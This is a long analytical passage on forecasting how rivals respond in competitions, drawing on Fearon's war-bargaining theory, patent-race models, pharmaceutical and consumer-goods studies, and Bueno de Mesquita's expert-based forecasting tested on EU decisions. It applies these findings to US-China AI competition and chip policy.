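Forecasters also face rivals who want to mislead them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states fight when war is costly and a settlement could leave both better off. One of his answers is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it.

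Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. A state with an 80 percent chance of winning expects 70 from war and its opponent expects 10, so both prefer any settlement that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90. If its chance is only 50 percent, the range is 40 to 60. A state with even odds would therefore gain by persuading its opponent that it has the higher chance. The opponent knows this, so it discounts such claims even when they are true. It may then offer 50 to a state that expects 70 from war, which would reject the offer and fight.

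States can also have reason to conceal their weapons programmes. Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet ICBM strength, while Soviet leaders denied that their biological programme existed. A forecaster who discounted Soviet boasts would have estimated missile strength well but missed the biological weapons. It helps to ask what a rival would gain from each kind of deception, because a state that wants concessions has reason to look strong, while one that is breaking a treaty has reason to look harmless.

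*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's argument to artificial superintelligence. Its author thinks private information raises the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, but sees commitment as the greater problem, because states may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

A rival's progress in AI is in some ways easier to see than Soviet missiles were. Companies sell access to their models, so outsiders can test them. Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month Chinese lag had no equivalent in 1960, when the CIA could not identify a single operational Soviet launch site with certainty. But public tests do not cover models that companies are still using only internally. The missile gap shows the risk of treating that lack of information as evidence that a rival has a large hidden lead, or that it has none.

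Biological weapons are probably the better comparison for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. Much of the Soviet programme operated inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. For AI, some contributors to the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues suggest an "AI cartel" to distinguish military from civilian applications. If governments cannot make that distinction, Jervis's reasoning implies that each will see the other's commercial progress as a threat.

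Biological weapons are also a precedent for progress spreading by imitation. Leitenberg notes that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed elements already visible in the earlier American programme. Chinese developers likewise learn from American models, according to ChinaTalk's analysis. A forecaster who attributed all Chinese progress to fear of the United States would therefore overestimate the effect of reassurance.

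The largest difference from the Cold War is that private firms do most AI development. Their spending depends heavily on customers and investors, so a forecaster who fitted Richardson's equations to American and Chinese defence budgets would miss most of the AI race.

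## Whether firms react as competition models predict

Business competition is a closer precedent for the AI race than missile programmes are, in that the competitors are companies. It also supplies far more data, because rival brands cut prices and launch advertising campaigns many times a year, and researchers can compare each response with a model's prediction.

### When a laggard gives up

Economists usually model a research race as a contest for a patent. The first firm to make the discovery gets the patent, and the others lose what they spent. A firm that has fallen behind may speed up, carry on or quit, depending largely on whether it could still take the lead.

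In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues first model a race in which a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has spent on the problem. One firm could profit from the research if it worked alone, but two would both expect a loss if they kept going until one won. A head start of a single day is enough to keep the rival out. The early firm would be the first to gain enough experience to make continuing worthwhile even against a rival. The late firm would still expect a loss at that point, so it would have to quit. It foresees this and never starts, even though it might have won with luck. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small lead.

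The argument fails if the prize is large enough for both firms to profit from racing to the end, because each then keeps racing regardless of what the other does. A company that values AGI highly enough would therefore not give up merely because it was behind.

A laggard may also stay in the race because it could leapfrog the leader. Suppose the research has two stages, and a firm working on either one needs five more years on average to finish it (a rate of 0.2 a year), however long it has already spent on that stage. The first stage costs 6 a year and the second costs 10. The patent is worth 100, and firms discount the future at 5 percent a year. By Fudenberg and colleagues' formulas, reaching the second stage is worth 40 to a firm that is alone there and about 22 to each of two firms that are both there.

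Once one firm has finished the first stage, a rival still working on it can expect to gain only 0.2 × 22 = 4.4 a year by continuing, less than the 6 it pays, so it quits. While both firms are in the first stage, each has a chance of getting the second stage to itself. That chance is worth 0.2 × 40 = 8 a year, more than the 6 each pays, so both keep going, even if one started years late. A forecaster using this model would expect a rival to quit suddenly after a competitor's breakthrough rather than cut back gradually as it fell behind.

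A firm that is behind can also catch up when its rival can't immediately see its moves. In the last of Fudenberg and colleagues' models, a firm can take one step per period, or two at more than twice the cost, and it learns what its rival did only when the period ends. Suppose one step costs 1, two steps cost 3 and the patent is worth 20. If two firms are level with four steps to go, both take two steps per period. Each spends 6 for an even chance of winning 20, so its expected profit is 4. A firm with no rival would take one step per period and earn 16.

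If one firm has three steps left and the other has four, the laggard quits 89 percent of the time. Otherwise it takes two steps and hopes that the leader has taken only one. The leader goes slowly 43 percent of the time. Hurrying is wasteful if the laggard has quit, but always going slowly would encourage the laggard to try to catch up. If the prize doubles to 40, the leader goes slowly only 18 percent of the time. A firm that is two or more steps behind always quits. As firms see each other's work sooner, even a one-step lead becomes decisive. Secrecy therefore gives the laggard a reason to stay in the race in this model, whereas it undermines restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model of AI firms.

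In other models, both firms stay in the race but make different levels of effort. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, find that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both try harder as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, reach similar conclusions for a two-stage race. Applied to AI, these models predict that American and Chinese developers will both invest more as the Chinese developers catch up.

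*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models a race in which the eventual winner often behaves exactly as it would if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner's behaviour only in the first stage, if at all. A leading company that ignores a competitor's announcements may therefore be acting in its own interests, and an observer could not tell it apart from a company that had never thought about the competitor.

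### Drug companies and disk-drive makers

Economics courses often illustrate these models with two drug companies racing to patent a molecule, and parts of the industry's history look like a race. In 1977 Squibb patented captopril, an ACE inhibitor. Competitors followed with similar drugs, bringing the total to at least 12.

Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson tested whether drug companies react to each other. They obtained confidential records from ten firms, five American and five European, which together did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. The records showed 20 years of spending on each narrowly defined research programme. Cockburn describes the results in *Risk and Return* (1999), a collection from Britain's Office of Health Economics.

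If the firms were racing, each should have spent more on a drug programme when its rivals did. Cockburn and Henderson found no correlation between a firm's spending and its rivals' spending. What a firm had spent the year before was almost the only predictor of its spending, though its sales of that class of drug had a small effect.

In the data, a firm whose rivals were 10 percent more productive than average, measured by important patents per dollar, was itself about 2 percent more productive than average. A race for a limited number of discoveries should produce the opposite pattern, because a rival's success would make a firm's own success less likely. Companies apparently learned from each other's discoveries, and there were many discoveries to make, so one company's patent did not end the competition.

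*Racing to Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson) is a little more cautious in its abstract. It reports a weak correlation between firms' investment after allowing for events that affected all of them, and says that these results can't by themselves rule out strategic behaviour. The patent-race models explain why. If a laggard quits when it falls too far behind and the leader then slows down, two firms can watch each other closely while their spending shows little or no positive correlation. The sample is also small and covers drug discovery but not later development, where firms may behave differently. Even so, a forecaster who knew a firm's last budget would have learned little more from its rivals' budgets. That resembles the evidence on military spending, although the drug study has better data and a direct control for new opportunities.

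*An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found that among makers of computer disk drives, firms trailing the leader innovated more. This agrees with Jennifer Reinganum's theoretical work but contradicts Harris and Vickers's 1987 model and Grossman and Shapiro's model, which predict that the leader makes more effort. Lerner controlled for technological opportunity, firms' access to finance and the turnover of firms in the industry. The effect was weaker where firms made drives for their own use or where there were many entrants. Firms in those positions had less reason to watch particular rivals, which supports the idea that the trailing firms were reacting.

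*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2013) suggests one reason why established firms may not lead. Igami studied disk-drive makers between 1981 and 1998 and estimated how much each of several motives affected when they innovated. The established firms had a strong motive to pre-empt newcomers and a substantial cost advantage over them, but they were reluctant to innovate because a new product would take sales from their old one. The prospect of losing those sales accounted for at least 51 percent of the difference in timing between established firms and entrants. A forecaster who counted only the value of being first would have wrongly expected the established firms to move early. The mistake would have been leaving the lost sales out of the payoffs, not assuming that firms pursue profit.

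The same omission could make a forecast about AI companies wrong if the model gives every company the same payoff for being first. A search company whose chatbot draws users away from its advertising has a reason to hold back, while a start-up has no advertising revenue to protect.

Research beyond these two industries supports theory in general more than it supports any one race model. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) reviewed the large literature on competition and innovation and found some support for the theory's predictions. Laboratory patent races gave conflicting results on who spends more. Leaders outspent followers in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, but in an experiment also called *Racing with uncertainty* they did so only when the followers were far behind.

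### How often firms answer an attack

Prices and advertising are easier to change than research budgets, so competition models have a better chance of predicting how firms adjust them. *Competitive Reactions to Advertising and Promotion Attacks* (Steenkamp, Nijs and colleagues, 2005) examined four years of data on more than 400 types of consumer product. It estimated how each brand's prices and advertising changed after a rival unexpectedly cut prices or increased advertising, and found that brands most often did not respond.

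A working draft of the study gives the following short-run figures, based on Dutch supermarket data for up to three leading brands in each of 442 product categories.

| Rival's move | No price-promotion response | No advertising response |
|---|---|---|
| Price promotion | 53.7% | 85.1% |
| Advertising | 68.3% | 82.5% |

Some of this inaction is unsurprising, since many brands seldom advertise. But even among brands that advertised regularly, fewer than half changed their own advertising in response to a rival's campaign. Brands that did respond didn't always retaliate. After a rival's price promotion, 30.4 percent of brands retaliated with promotions of their own, and 15.9 percent cut back on theirs.

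Based on those figures, a forecaster who gave promotional retaliation a 90 percent chance every time would have had an average Brier score of about 0.57, much worse than the 0.21 from always giving it a 30 percent chance. The second forecaster could make that forecast by counting what similar firms did before, without any theory of the rival's interests.

Inaction can still be in a firm's interests. In the draft, 60.4 percent of price promotions had no detectable effect on the other brand's sales, 20.4 percent increased them and 19.2 percent reduced them. If an attack does no harm, a profit-maximising firm has little reason to pay for a counterattack. The sales figures include the effect of any response, so some attacks may have been harmless because the brand under attack retaliated. But the draft attributes most of the lack of harm to how shoppers behaved, and the published paper concludes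 that passivity is often a sound strategy.

The behavior of the brands that did retaliate is harder to explain as careful calculation. They often chose a method that did little for them, such as answering advertising with ineffective advertising of their own. In the draft, retaliation with promotions was stronger when the rival's promotion had taken more sales from the brand and when the attacker was powerful, but weaker when the brand was heavily outmatched. A brand's interests therefore helped predict when it would respond, but were less useful for predicting how, since firms tended to respond with the same marketing tool the rival had used.

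These percentages are a limited guide to other industries. "No response" means the statistical model detected no change, so it includes small responses. Supermarket brands can also ignore most of their rivals' promotions because sales soon return to normal. An AI company that expects a rival's new model to take its largest customers permanently has more reason to respond.

### Where an equilibrium model did better

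In the 1990s, the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble replaced many of its promotions and coupons with lower everyday prices, a policy it called value pricing. *Predicting Competitive Response to a Major Policy Change* (Ailawadi, Kopalle and Neslin, 2005) used this episode to test whether a game-theoretic model could predict how competitors and a retailer would respond. The test closely resembles a conditional forecast, because the model takes Procter & Gamble's move as given and predicts the responses.

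Ailawadi and colleagues estimated how shoppers had responded to prices and promotions before the policy began. They put those estimates into a Stackelberg game, in which one firm moves first and the others choose their best response after seeing its move. The game's solution gave a recommended price and level of promotion for each competitor and for the retailer. The researchers then compared these recommendations with the actual responses.

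The model had significant predictive power. It predicted better than a reaction function estimated from firms' past responses to each other. It also predicted better than a simpler game in which the retailer did not act strategically, so correctly identifying the strategic players improved the predictions.

A reaction function is likely to be poor at predicting responses to a move such as value pricing, because firms have not responded to anything like it before. A competitor that matches a one-week discount may not match a permanent price change. A payoff model can still work for a new move if the things that determine profit, here shoppers' habits, stay much the same. A deliberate slowdown in AI would be a similarly new move, and past responses to product launches may be a poor guide to how rivals would respond.

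This success is still only modest evidence that the model can forecast rivals' responses. Ailawadi and colleagues studied one episode and published their test years after the competitors had responded. They used demand data from before the change, which limited their freedom to fit the model to the known outcome, but they could still choose the model's form with hindsight. Significant predictive power also means only that the recommendations were statistically related to what happened, not that a manager could have relied on each prediction.

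Grocery pricing is an unusually favourable setting for equilibrium models. Firms set prices repeatedly, quickly learn how much they sold and can estimate how a price change affects profit. A manager who misjudges a promotion can do better next time, and an outside analyst can estimate the payoffs from much the same data. A drug company, by contrast, may wait years to learn whether a research programme was worth the money. The comparison covers only a few industries, but it suggests that equilibrium models will do best where decisions recur, results arrive quickly and profit is measurable.

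AI companies make some decisions that meet these conditions and others that don't. The following ratings are rough judgements.

| Decision | How often it recurs | When results arrive | How well outsiders can estimate the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of access to a model | Often | Days or weeks | Fairly well, with usage data |
| Release date of a model | Several times a year | Weeks or months | Partly |
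| Spending on data centres | About once a year | Years | Poorly |
| Whether to race to AGI | Perhaps once | When AGI arrives | Hardly at all |

A forecaster might predict a rival's price cut quite well without having any special insight into whether that rival would join a slowdown, so success with prices would not justify confidence about AGI.

### Reaction or shared opportunity among AI companies

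Release dates are a useful middle case because they involve both ordinary profits and safety. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that each choose whether to deploy an AI system immediately or test it first. A company that deploys an unsafe system can withdraw it in the next period, but must pay for some of the harm already done. A company that deploys first gets a larger share of the later market.

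Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that both companies' systems are unsafe and an 80 percent chance that both are safe. A company that deploys immediately earns 10 if its system is safe and loses 50 if not, so its expected payoff in the first period is −2. Testing reveals whether the systems are safe before the second period. If they are, companies that deployed at the same time earn 10 each in that period, while a company that deployed first earns 15 and its slower rival earns 5. These invented numbers give the following expected payoffs over both periods.

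| | Rival tests | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests** | 8, 8 | 4, 10 |
| **Deploys** | 10, 4 | 6, 6 |

Deploying immediately is the dominant strategy, although both companies would do better if both tested. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. If the first company's later profit is 12 instead of 15 and its rival's is 8 instead of 5, testing becomes dominant. The forecast therefore depends on how many customers a late company could win back, which outsiders can try to measure from market shares.

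Competition can also slow deployment. When testing is imprecise and two companies' systems are likely to share the same faults, one company can wait to see whether its rival's system causes trouble. Choi and colleagues find that as the chance of an unsafe system rises, companies go from deploying too early to waiting for each other, and then to neither deploying early. A company that delays its model after a rival's launch may therefore be using the rival's system to learn whether its own is safe.

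For some parameter values, the model has several equilibria, and companies deploy early only because each expects the other to do so. Choi and colleagues call this fear of missing out. They offer little evidence that it drives real AI companies, mainly a 2023 remark by the head of Google Cloud and a 2026 trade press article. They explain how a race to the bottom could arise, but they don't test whether companies behave this way.

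Testing whether AI companies react to rivals as competition models predict would be difficult, because two companies can act alike without reacting to each other. They buy similar chips, read the same research and hire from the same pool of engineers. If a new training method makes better models possible, several companies will release better models at about the same time.

Coincidence alone can produce what looks like a rapid response. Suppose a company has five rivals, each of which releases a major model at random times, once every ten weeks on average. The chance that at least one rival will release a model in the two weeks after any given launch is 63 percent. A reporter could therefore say that most launches provoked a reply even if the companies ignored one another. A rival that does reply within days has at most brought forward the release of something it already had, since training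 a new model takes longer than that.

It is also hard to tell whether a price cut is a reaction to a rival. If cheaper chips reduce every company's costs, prices will fall across the industry even without a price war. A price cut is better evidence of a reaction if it comes soon after a rival's cut, the company's own costs have not changed, and the company lowers prices only on products that compete with the rival's.

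Cockburn and Henderson's drug study offers a model for studying spending. They identified the 100 most cited papers in the life sciences each year and treated their publication as a sign of new technical opportunity. They accounted for these events before testing whether firms followed each other. A similar study of AI would start with a company's earlier investment plans, add measures of technical progress and customer demand, and then test whether rivals' spending improved the forecast. Without those steps, rising budgets at several companies could equally reflect a shared belief that AI will be profitable or fear of each other.

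The drug study also gives reason not to treat every rival's advance as a loss. A laggard that learns from the leader, as Chinese AI developers do through distillation, can stay in the race when its costs would otherwise force it out. The simplest patent-race models predict that it would drop out. If the leader then slows down and the laggard does too because it has less to copy, a forecaster could easily mistake this for a decision to reciprocate.

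The clearest evidence of a reaction would come from an event that affected one company and left the technology unchanged. If a lawsuit or a security breach delayed one company's release, for example, its rivals would still have the same chips, methods and customers. Harris and Vickers's 1987 model predicts that a leader would try harder if the delay let its pursuer catch up, and ease off if the delay left the pursuer further behind. Researchers could record each rival's planned release date before the delay and check whether it later changed.

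## Estimating interests from experts, faction by faction

Race models usually give a whole government one set of payoffs, and outsiders can't observe those payoffs. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, developed a forecasting method that addresses both problems. (He is not the Bueno de Mesquita who co-wrote the 2026 model of AI firms.) Forecasters divide a government into factions, add outside groups with a stake in the decision, and ask experts what each one wants. They then use a model to forecast the policy that will result from bargaining among them all. CIA analysts have used the method, and it is the best-known attempt to predict political decisions from interests.

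The model in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) requires experts to place each stakeholder on a scale of possible decisions, for example from 0 to 100. This position is what the stakeholder is arguing for, which may differ from what it privately wants most. The experts also estimate its influence, meaning how far it could persuade others if everyone tried as hard as they could, and its salience, meaning how high a priority the issue is for it. They don't have to predict the decision.

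### The weighted mean

The simplest way to turn these numbers into a forecast is to average the positions, giving more weight to stakeholders that are influential and care about the issue. If each stakeholder has position *x*, influence *p* and salience *s*, the forecast is

Σ*xps* / Σ*ps*,

where Σ means the sum over all stakeholders. Political scientists call this the compromise model.

Suppose a government is deciding how many imported AI chips to admit, on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (all). The factions and numbers in this example are invented.

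| Faction | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight (influence × salience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic chip-makers | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| AI developers | 100 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Economic planners | 40 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |

The weighted positions add up to 66.8 and the weights to 1.64, so the forecast is about 41. If the developers' salience halves, perhaps because they have found another source of computing power, their weight falls to 0.25 and the forecast falls to about 30.

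The weighted median, the position with half the weight on either side, is less stable. It starts at 40, close to the mean, but drops to 0 when the developers' salience halves, because the chip-makers then hold just over half the weight.

Mistakes in the inputs can move the forecast just as much. If the experts' estimates of the developers' influence range from 0.2 to 0.8, the forecast ranges from 27 to 50. Real experts can disagree by more than that. Golub (2020) reports in *Power in the European Union* that fifteen people who knew about EU decisions rated each member state's power from 0 to 100. Their ratings ranged from 0 to 95 for Luxembourg and from 10 to 80 for Ireland, possibly because the raters had different kinds of decisions in mind.

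### Threats and concessions

The weighted mean doesn't describe how the factions bargain. In Bueno de Mesquita's original model, stakeholders challenge each other, and a challenge is a demand that the other side adopt the challenger's position. The expected utility (expected payoff) to A of challenging B is

*S* × [*P* × *U*(win) + (1 − *P*) × *U*(lose)] + (1 − *S*) × *U*(win).

Here *S* is B's salience, which the model also uses as the probability that B resists. If B resists, A wins with probability *P*, which depends on both sides' power and the support they expect from others. If B doesn't resist, A gets what it wants.

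The expected utility of leaving B alone is

*Q* × *U*(same) + (1 − *Q*) × [*T* × *U*(better) + (1 − *T*) × *U*(worse)].

*Q* is the chance that nothing changes, which Bueno de Mesquita sets at 0.5 unless he has a better estimate. *T* is the chance that any change suits A. He assumes that stakeholders who move voluntarily move towards the weighted median, so *T* is 1 if the median lies between A and B. A has reason to challenge B if the first expression is larger than the second.

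In the chip example, suppose winning is worth 1, losing 0, no change 0.5 and a change for the better 0.6. The planners are slightly closer to the chip-makers than to the developers, so they support the chip-makers. If their support equals their weight times the difference in distance, it is 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.084. The chip-makers' chance of winning is then 0.804/1.304, or 0.617.

The developers' salience is 1, so they are certain to resist, which makes challenging them worth 0.617 to the chip-makers. Leaving the developers alone is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55, so the chip-makers challenge. For the developers, challenging the chip-makers is worth 0.9 × 0.383 + 0.1 = 0.445, so they would rather leave the chip-makers alone.

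The model does this for every pair of stakeholders. Each stakeholder also estimates how its rival sees the contest, which makes four calculations per pair. Stakeholders know each other's positions, influence and salience, but not how much risk the others will accept (Arregui, Stokman and Thomson, 2004, *Bargaining in the European Union and Shifts in Actors' Policy Positions*). Some stakeholders shift their positions in response to challenges, and a new round begins. Bargaining stops when stakeholders expect to lose more than they gain from another round.

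Bueno de Mesquita's newer model needs a fourth number from the experts, called resolve. It runs from 0, for a stakeholder that refuses any compromise, to 100, for one that will accept any deal, so despite the name, a lower score means more determination. Stakeholders in the new model are also unsure what kind of rival they face. A hawk would rather coerce a rival than compromise, even if it takes some losses, while a dove would rather compromise. A retaliatory stakeholder defends itself when coerced, while a pacific one gives in to avoid further losses. Each stakeholder first assumes that its rival is equally likely to be a hawk or a dove, and equally likely to be retaliatory or pacific, then revises these beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence.

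For example, suppose the chip-makers value a compromise at 0.65, a successful threat at 0.9 and a fight at 0.3, after subtracting losses. If they think the developers are equally likely to be retaliatory or pacific, a threat has an expected value of 0.6, so they offer a compromise. The developers then make a concession to the planners that a retaliatory group would make 40 percent of the time and a pacific one 80 percent of the time. The chip-makers now put the chance that the developers are retaliatory at one in three. This raises the expected value of a threat to 0.7, so they threaten.

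Each pair plays the game in both directions, so three factions play six games and the seventeen participants in EU decisions play 272. Stakeholders look only one round ahead because nobody knows how long bargaining will last. The model discards proposals that aren't credible and forecasts a weighted mean of the rest, smoothed over neighbouring rounds. Bueno de Mesquita acknowledges that some of its rules are arbitrary, including the one for ending bargaining.

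### The claim of 90 percent accuracy

The original model's reputation owes much to a report that it was right about 90 percent of the time in more than 1,700 real cases. Bueno de Mesquita attributes the figure to Stanley Feder, a former CIA political analyst who published evaluations of the model in 1995 and 2002. Bueno de Mesquita also admits the figure's meaning is less clear than he would like, because most published assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy.

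Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher who ran his own experiments on predicting conflicts, challenged the claim in 2002. He pointed out that, by Feder's count, the government analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90 percent of the time. If accuracy were the only consideration, the CIA would have had no need to run the model.

Bueno de Mesquita replies that Green left out the rest of Feder's results. Feder distinguished forecasts that were on target, or roughly right, from those that hit the bull's-eye. According to Bueno de Mesquita, the model hit the bull's-eye about 60 percent of the time, and the analysts half as often. He adds that when the two disagreed, the model was right.

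These claims are compatible. If a government admitted 40 percent of imported chips, an analyst who had predicted a partial ban would have been right about the direction, but a model that had predicted 41 percent would have been much more precise. That precision would help someone negotiating an import quota. It would matter less to someone who only wanted to know whether China would slow down at all, and Feder's figures show no clear advantage for the model on questions of direction.

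Beating individual analysts also doesn't show that the game theory helped, because averaging the analysts' forecasts can beat them too. Suppose three analysts forecast 20, 40 and 70, and the outcome is 45. They miss by 18 points on average, but the average of their forecasts, 43, misses by only 2. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for testing expert forecasts, argued that Bueno de Mesquita's model might only be doing this kind of averaging. He also objected that a 90 percent hit rate means little if the questions are easy or the model raises many false alarms.

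In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) responds by listing 18 of the questions analysts applied the model to, including who would replace Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. Most of them don't look easy, but the list doesn't show how often a simple rule, such as predicting no change, would have answered them correctly.

In the same article, Bueno de Mesquita compares the newer model with a no-change forecast on a different subject. Using only data from 1980, the model forecast how democratic each of about 100 countries would be in each year from 1981 to 2008. The no-change forecast had a smaller average error in the 1980s, but the model did better on almost every measure after 1990. He says that the model was ahead of events in the first decade. Even so, a forecaster who adopted it in 1980 would have had mostly worse forecasts for ten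 years. He also designed the test with hindsight, since he ran it after the Cold War had ended and used a model and a measure of leaders' flexibility that he developed in the 2000s.

Forecasts published in advance avoid that problem. Bueno de Mesquita's 2009 book, *The Predictioneer's Game*, predicted that the Copenhagen climate summit would fail when, by his account, mainstream opinion expected otherwise. This is some evidence for the model, but it is only one forecast, and he judged its accuracy himself.

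### Tests on European Union decisions

The EU provides a much better test because several models forecast the same decisions from the same data. Researchers interviewed experts about 162 disputed issues in 66 legislative proposals made before the EU's 2004 enlargement. They recorded what the fifteen member states, the European Commission and the European Parliament wanted, how much each cared, and where the decision fell on a scale from 0 to 100.

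Achen (2009) found in *Evaluating political decision-making models* that the weighted mean predicted these decisions at least as well as any of the more complex models. Bueno de Mesquita acknowledges this. Golub concludes from Achen's results that a plain average of the positions, ignoring influence and salience, was just as accurate.

In *Evidence with insight*, Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén report that Bueno de Mesquita's original model did only slightly better than models based on formal voting procedures and much worse than the weighted mean. In a smaller EU study in 1994, it had done as well as the weighted mean or a little better, but they attribute that result to luck.

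In 2011 Bueno de Mesquita retested both of his models on the 162 issues and on nine others for which experts had estimated resolve. The table gives the average error in points, with the median error in brackets, when all participants have equal influence.

| Forecast | All 162 issues | 111 new issues | 37 issues with no fallback policy | 9 issues with resolve data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 22.8 (12.7) | 23.4 (12.9) | 16.9 (8.2) | 8.9 (7.7) |
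| Original model | 30.2 (20.5) | 31.1 (20.0) | 29.4 (10.0) | 21.5 (18.5) |
| Weighted mean | 22.5 (14.4) | 23.8 (14.5) | 19.4 (8.6) | 11.8 (12.5) |
| Median position | 28.2 (20.0) | 27.9 (20.0) | 19.8 (5.0) | 29.4 (20.0) |

For comparison, if decisions were spread evenly along the scale, someone who always guessed 50 would miss by 25 points on average. Most of the average errors are larger than the matching median errors, probably because a few forecasts missed badly. Large misses can easily happen when a decision is all or nothing. If a government must admit all imported chips or none, a forecast of 41 will miss by at least 41 points.

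Across all 162 issues, the new model's average error is about the same as the weighted mean's, and its median error is slightly smaller. A different bargaining model, which Gerald Schneider and others tested in 2010, had an average error of 19.5, lower than either.

Bueno de Mesquita considers the full set of issues a poor test of his theory. His models assume that participants may coerce each other, but EU members deal with each other constantly and can trade favours. Schneider and colleagues also think this mismatch explains the original model's poor results. They note that EU members try to reach unanimity even when the rules let a majority decide, and that frequent threats would undermine that habit.

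The 37 issues with no fallback policy fit the models' assumptions better, because members couldn't return to an existing agreement. On these, the new model's average error was 2.5 points lower than the weighted mean's. But this advantage depends on giving every member equal influence. When Bueno de Mesquita instead based influence on voting power for issues decided by majority, both average errors were 19.7. With that change, the new model did worse than the weighted mean on the 111 new issues, with an average error of 28.0 compared with 24.7.

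Bueno de Mesquita justifies giving EU members equal influence by arguing that they treat each other more or less as equals. But when he chose which versions to include in a further statistical comparison, he also cited their closer fit to the outcomes, which a forecaster could not have known. In that comparison, an automatic procedure selected the new model for each of the more competitive groups of issues and the weighted mean for all 162 issues together. This is some evidence that modelling threats helps when bargaining is hard, although such a procedure can select one of two similar predictors even when it is only slightly better.

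Forecasting a group's decision also differs from forecasting its members' moves, which are more like a rival's response in an AI race. Arregui and colleagues tested forecasts of 1,000 final positions that individual governments and EU institutions took at the end of bargaining.

| Forecast | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 22.0 |
| Everybody moves to the weighted mean | 25.2 |
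| Model of members trading concessions | 26.5 |
| Bueno de Mesquita's original model | 28.7 |

The participants kept their initial positions in 49 percent of cases, so the no-change forecast was right that often. The original model correctly predicted whether a participant would stay put, or which way it would move, in 43.5 percent of cases, and the model of traded concessions did so in 51.7 percent.

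One of the disputes was about banning words such as "light" and "mild" from cigarette packets. The original model correctly predicted that Denmark and Greece would keep their positions. It also predicted that Belgium, Finland, Italy and Sweden would retreat from demanding a wider ban, but they held firm. It expected the Netherlands and Portugal to stick to a narrow ban, but they moved most of the way towards the wider one. A negotiator who relied on the model would have put pressure on the wrong governments.

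### How much the game theory adds

The nine issues with resolve data offer a rough way to separate the value of the inputs from the value of the game theory. Bueno de Mesquita reran the new model with everyone's resolve set to 50, which removed the experts' information about it. The average error rose from 8.9 to 22.2 points. The weighted mean, which doesn't use resolve, had an average error of 11.8 points. The new model's error was therefore about 3 points lower than the weighted mean's when it had all four inputs, but about 10 points higher without the information about resolve.

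Nine issues are too few to be confident in the 3-point advantage. The test also didn't include a simple average that used resolve, so some of the advantage may come from the extra information. In the chip example, suppose the chip-makers' resolve is 20, the developers' 60 and the planners' 80. Multiplying each faction's weight by its unwillingness to compromise (0.8, 0.4 and 0.2) lowers the forecast from 41 to 27 without simulating any threats.

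Most of the method's accuracy therefore seems to come from the experts' inputs. In the EU tests, the new model's simulated bargaining reduced the average error by 3 points at best, while the original model's bargaining made the forecasts worse. Game theory was also somewhat useful in suggesting that influence and salience matter, and Achen showed that the weighted mean approximates a standard solution to a bargaining game when everyone would much rather agree than fail. But the plain average did as well on EU decisions, so influence and salience added little there.

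Better inputs might improve forecasts more than a better game model would, though the gain is easy to exaggerate. Golub used a computer to find the power scores that made the weighted mean fit the EU decisions best. These scores cut the average error by 12 to 68 percent, depending on the legislative procedure. The largest improvement came from fitting seventeen scores to only twelve issues, so chance probably accounts for much of it. For another procedure, the best-fitting scores gave Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom no power.

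### Using the method on AI policy

Bueno de Mesquita designed his models for negotiations in which someone could use threats, and he doesn't expect them to predict outcomes that market forces decide. They could apply to a government's decision on chip imports or the terms of an agreement to inspect data centres, but not to the price of access to an AI model if competition sets it. The forecaster must also place the possible decisions on a scale, which is easier for an import quota than for a choice between several kinds of treaty.

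The EU results are little help in predicting whether negotiations will fail, because the researchers included only proposals that ended in a decision. Talks about an AI slowdown might well end without a decision. Bueno de Mesquita's models allow for breakdown, but a weighted mean always produces a compromise, even when nobody would accept it. A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance of reaching any agreement separately.

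To forecast how China would respond to an American slowdown, an analyst could ask several China specialists to list the groups with a stake in the decision and independently estimate the formula's inputs for each group. The analyst would then ask how those estimates would change if the United States slowed down. The forecast of China's response depends mostly on these changes. In the chip example, the fall from 41 to 30 came entirely from assuming that the developers' salience would halve, which could not be derived from the formula.

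Bueno de Mesquita often runs his models many times with varied inputs and reports a 95 percent interval around the forecast. In the chip example, uncertainty about one faction's influence alone produced forecasts ranging from 27 to 50. If China specialists disagree about several factions as widely as the EU experts disagreed about Luxembourg, the interval could include both a near-total ban and fairly open imports.

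## Rivals whose interests are contested from within

A forecaster needs to know what each faction wants only if factions change what the government does, and many political scientists think they do. The US-China dispute over AI chips is a good test because the two governments have repeatedly acted and responded to each other since October 2022.

### Routines, bargains and approval at home

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, made the best-known case against treating a government as a single actor in *Essence of Decision* (1971). He explained the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with a rational-actor model and then with two alternatives. In his organisational model, a government is a collection of large organisations that follow routines, so its next action will probably look like its last. In his bureaucratic model, officials with different jobs and interests bargain over policy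 and may end up with one that none of them wanted.

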